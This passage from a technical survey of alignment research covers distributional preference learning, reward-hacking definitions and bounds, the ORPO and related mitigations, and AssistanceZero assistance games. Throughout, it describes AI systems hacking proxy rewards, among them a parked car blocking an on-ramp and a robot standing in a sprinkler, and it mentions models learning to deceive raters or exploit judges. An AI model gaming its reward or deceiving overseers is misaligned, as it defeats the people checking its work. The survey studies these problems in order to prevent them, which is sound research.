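Later work has mostly accepted the Borda result and debated whether developers should want it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far the average utility from a training method can fall below the best achievable. When β, a measure of how reliably people choose the option they value more, is large, RLHF can fall short by a factor of at least about β, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a limit on that movement, the factor can grow exponentially in β. Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no rival beats in pairwise comparisons, keeps the factor to about β/2, and no method can guarantee better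 if each person judges only one pair. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) offer developers a choice of training objectives, each matching a different voting rule.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues did not propose another voting rule. Their remedy, distributional preference learning (DPL), gives each answer a range of scores, so that developers can at least see where the hidden context matters. In one version each answer has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts

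P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, spreads the probability over a fixed list of possible scores. In both, a wide distribution is supposed to reflect disagreement between hidden contexts, which more data would not remove.

They tested DPL on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The hidden context was which criterion applied. They then had the trained models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which a model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model agreed with the raters about ordinary requests.

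| Method | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| DPL, normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| DPL, categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

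DPL on its own did worse than the standard method. The cautious versions improved on the standard method by scoring an answer at the 1st percentile of its score distribution instead of at the average. A helpful but harmful answer has a high average and a wide spread, so its 1st percentile is low. The best version roughly halved the jailbreak rate and lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. These results cover only the scoring models, since the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

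DPL also detected the mixture without seeing the labels. In the normal version, the answers explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. In the categorical version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions show the drop, but their values for the same data differ so much that a single value means little without another to compare it with.

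Siththaranjan and colleagues did not determine when DPL recovers the true distribution, and there is reason to doubt that it does. The formula treats the scores of the two answers as independent, although the same person judges both by the same criterion. An even split between two answers is also ambiguous, because everyone may be indifferent or each half may strongly prefer a different answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, but two can under mild conditions.

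Other researchers have kept the idea of a distribution but changed the training. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses the version of DPL that predicts a normal distribution as a baseline, and points out that it ignores ties and treats slight preferences like strong ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with one that can have several peaks. Its models produce multiple peaks more often when human raters disagree strongly. A normal distribution could show that disagreement only as a wider spread.

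## Reward hacking and assistance games, 2023 to 2026

Laidlaw's work on preferences is about where a proxy reward comes from, and his work on reward hacking is about how far a system can safely optimise a given proxy. In the workshop paper *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2023) proposed keeping the trained system close to a safe policy, as RLHF does, but measuring closeness differently. RLHF compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation, while their method compares the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They tried the method, called ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization), in a gridworld and a simulation of autonomous vehicles.

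*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) added a definition of reward hacking and a theorem about how to prevent it.

### The definition

A definition of reward hacking needs a criterion for which proxy rewards are sensible. Earlier researchers had defined an "unhackable" proxy, but found that only a rescaled copy of the true reward qualified. The definition also needs a threshold for how bad the result must be to count as hacking, since optimising a proxy rarely gives the best possible outcome.

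Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy π_ref to answer both questions. A reward R̃ is a proxy for R if the two are positively correlated over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits:

E_ref[ (R̃ − J(π_ref, R̃)) / σ_R̃ × (R − J(π_ref, R)) / σ_R ] = r > 0,

where σ_R̃ and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ ends up with

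J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R).

In his 2025 talk, Laidlaw described the reference policy as the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it. In one of the paper's examples, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers, and the true goal is short commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy because faster traffic means shorter commutes in normal driving. But the policy with the highest average speed parks a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars behind the parked one never arrive. People rarely park on on-ramps, so the correlation in normal driving can't be used to predict what happens when a car is parked there.

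The definition is relative to a reference policy, so the same driving could count as reward hacking if the reference is a good driver and as an improvement if it is a bad one. This suits a designer deciding whether to replace an existing policy, but a policy can avoid reward hacking by this definition and still perform poorly.

### The theorem

The theorem measures the distance between two policies by the chi-squared divergence of their occupancy measures:

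χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1 ],

where μ is the share of time that a policy spends on each pair, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the new policy does only things that take up half of the reference policy's time, in the same proportions as before. Every ratio is then 2, so the divergence is 1. If it does only things that take up a fifth of that time, the divergence is 4. If it does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

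Let G be the gain in true reward over the reference policy and G̃ the gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · ( G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

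With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the proxy gain is 1 and the divergence is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement. The proxy gain in the first case is the largest possible at that divergence, because it can never exceed √χ². The bound is therefore positive only if the policy achieves more than 60% of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence from the reference policy. With r = 0.3, it would need more than 95%.

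The theorem suggests maximising

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²).

This differs from the usual RLHF penalty in two ways. First, it uses occupancy measures, which matters because small changes in action can add up. Suppose a system has a 1% chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one it can never leave. Raising that chance to 2% hardly changes the distribution of actions, but in the paper's construction, with a discount factor of 0.99, it cuts the good state's share of the time spent in those two states from a half to a third. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

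The second difference is the type of divergence. If the new policy does something a thousand times as often as the reference policy, the KL penalty for it is about 7 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), while the chi-squared penalty is 999. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, so only the type of divergence matters. For agents that use tools or hold long conversations, the first difference also matters.

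ORPO estimates the occupancy ratio because computing it directly is infeasible in a large environment. It trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and uses its output as an estimate of the ratio's logarithm. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the new policy goes too often, updates the policy with PPO, and repeats.

### Five environments

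Besides traffic, the experiments covered lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, RLHF on a small language model, and a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy left out political costs, and the insulin proxy favoured cheap treatment over health. The tomato robot could stand in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes look watered. In the RLHF experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

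The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, usual KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
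| Proxy, chi-squared occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, all five systems hacked the reward. The new penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic and insulin, but only 11% in the pandemic. A KL penalty on how often the policy visits each state did better in the pandemic, scoring −10.24. For insulin, too, switching to occupancy measures mattered far more than the choice of divergence, since a KL penalty on occupancy measures scored −48.9. In the tomato world, both the switch to occupancy measures and the change of divergence were necessary.

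In the RLHF experiments, chi-squared regularization improved only slightly on the starting model, and its main advantage over KL regularization was reliability. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's and preferred the trained model's 52% to 54% of the time in all five chi-squared runs. With KL regularization, the range was 12% to 54% because one run resulted in reward hacking.

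These comparisons make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best weight, which a real designer could not do. In traffic, insulin and tomatoes, the best weight for the chi-squared occupancy penalty was 0.2 proxy standard deviations, which matches the theorem only for a correlation of about 0.98. Without the true reward, a designer risks setting the weight too low or too high. In traffic, halving the best weight made the results vary so widely that some runs must have hacked the reward. For insulin, raising the best weight fivefold gave a result of −113.3, well below the reference policy's. An exact solution at that weight could not do worse than the reference policy, so the training or the estimated divergence must be at fault.

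### If the reference policy or the proxy is poor

The method needs a value for r, and measuring r directly would require the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues partly address this for learned rewards by showing that r is at least 0.8 if the mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. But this error is relative to what people actually want, and a reward model can predict raters' choices well and still be wrong about what people want if the raters make systematic mistakes or hidden context affects their judgements.

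The quality of the reference policy is a harder problem. The paper proves that if the reference policy is nearly optimal, any policy with a non-negative bound is nearly optimal too. If no policy has a positive bound, the system can at least keep using the reference policy. The paper also constructs cases in which some policy is better on both rewards but the bound is never positive.

All their experiments began with reasonably competent reference policies, such as an imitation of a standard model of human driving or of a tuned insulin controller. For the tomato robot, they trained the reference on the true reward and then added random actions. The method is much less useful for discovering strategies that the reference policy almost never tries. If the reference does something once in 10,000 steps and the new policy does it half the time, the divergence is about 2,500. With r = 0.8, the proxy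 gain would have to exceed 30 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, retested ORPO in the same five environments. They found that its policies still visited some situations that the reference policy never reached, because the discriminator had too little training to penalise them properly. More training reduced the problem. They also replaced the objective with one that maximises the true reward in the worst case, over every reward function with correlation r to the proxy. Their bound is

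G ≥ r · G̃ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G̃²).

In the example with r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this raises the guarantee at divergence 1 from 0.5 to 0.8. At divergence 4 it is still negative, at −0.24. The two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the new one gives a stronger guarantee but does not cover any additional policies. In the experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they still lack a principled way to choose r. They searched for the value with the best worst-case return and ended up with values from 0.3 to 0.9.

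*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes another approach, which needs no reference policy. The system predicts how its policy would change if it learned from a new experience, and discards the experience if the resulting policy scores lower under its current estimate of value. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. However, the method needs initial data without any hacking, and for the gridworlds the researchers collected this data with the opportunity to hack removed.

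Laidlaw's paper with Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt, *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), is about improving a language model that learned from unreliable demonstrations. The usual next step is preference optimisation, for example DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the model directly on comparisons between answers. If the comparisons are unreliable too, a strong penalty for departing from the original model keeps the new one close to a poor starting point, while a weak penalty lets it overfit the errors. Iterative label refinement instead uses the comparisons to correct the training examples. When a judge prefers the model's answer to the original demonstration, the answer replaces it, and the researchers retrain the model from scratch on the revised set. This allows large changes without repeatedly optimising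 the same model on unreliable comparisons. The method beat DPO both with simulated supervisors and with people working under time pressure.

In a May 2026 preprint, Laidlaw moves from preventing unfamiliar behaviour to detecting it. The preprint reports that adding a detector of unusual text helps safety monitors catch somewhat more new kinds of failure, though they still miss many.

### AssistanceZero

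All these methods leave the system with a fixed score to maximise. In an assistance game, the assistant instead has to work out the person's goal while it helps. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF and argues that RLHF creates two bad incentives. A model may learn to deceive raters, because they can be fooled. It also does better by attempting a complete answer at once than by asking what the person meant, because RLHF rewards single responses.

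The person and the assistant share a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. The assistant must choose its actions based on the history of the game. Its reward depends on the real goal, so it gains nothing by deceiving the person, and asking a question can be worth the time it takes. Earlier experiments had used fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the goal quickly becomes intractable.

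The new test was a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. The person sees a plan of a house, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten block types (including air), with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

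PPO failed at this. An untrained assistant usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so it soon learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra help, it built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues thought PPO was struggling to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from a single noisy score.

AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves before choosing a move. In those games, the rules and the score are known, but here both the person's next move and the points depend on the hidden goal. The network therefore also uses the history to estimate the probability of each block type at each position and to predict the person's next action. The search uses these predictions to simulate what would happen after each possible move. For example,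 if the network gives a block a 70% chance of being right, placing it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. After each batch of games, the network trains on the actual goals, the person's actual moves and the search's choices.

Working with the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search switched off after training, so its advantage over PPO did not depend on extra computation during play.

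### The simulated person

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with a real one, so the researchers compared eight models of human players, using recordings of five people playing 18 games, half of them with an experienced player as the assistant. Two models trained only to earn points predicted human moves badly and built far too fast. One of them, an approximation of Boltzmann rationality, finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. This matches what Laidlaw and Dragan had found in Overcooked. Models that imitated the recordings predicted moves well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The best compromise, piKL, combined imitation with tree search and built at nearly the human pace.

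With that model simulating the human user, AssistanceZero reduced the number of human actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the usual chatbot training process, reduced it only to 241.

In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice. The other four, in random order, were alone, with each of the two AI assistants and with a human expert. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others.

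The study did not include a full RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF does not fit the game well, because raters could hardly judge whether a single step left was better than a step up. The fine-tuned assistant was also at a disadvantage. It first learned from 10,000 simulated games, but it had examples of actual assistance from only about nine recorded games, while AssistanceZero trained at length with the exact score. The result is therefore strong evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but much weaker evidence that they would beat RLHF.

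The paper offers only a plan for language models. The actions would be messages, and the goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions during a long conversation.

The plan has two weak points. The model that plays the person would have to imitate realistically how people explain themselves, change their minds and overlook errors, and even in Minecraft most candidate models imitated people poorly. The judge is also a new proxy. Because the judge is given the task, an assistant could not raise its score just by fooling the person, but it might learn to exploit the judge's errors. Programming is probably the easiest place to start, because hidden tests could represent the goal and the assistant would benefit from fixing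 bugs that the person had missed, though passing the tests is still only a proxy for working software.
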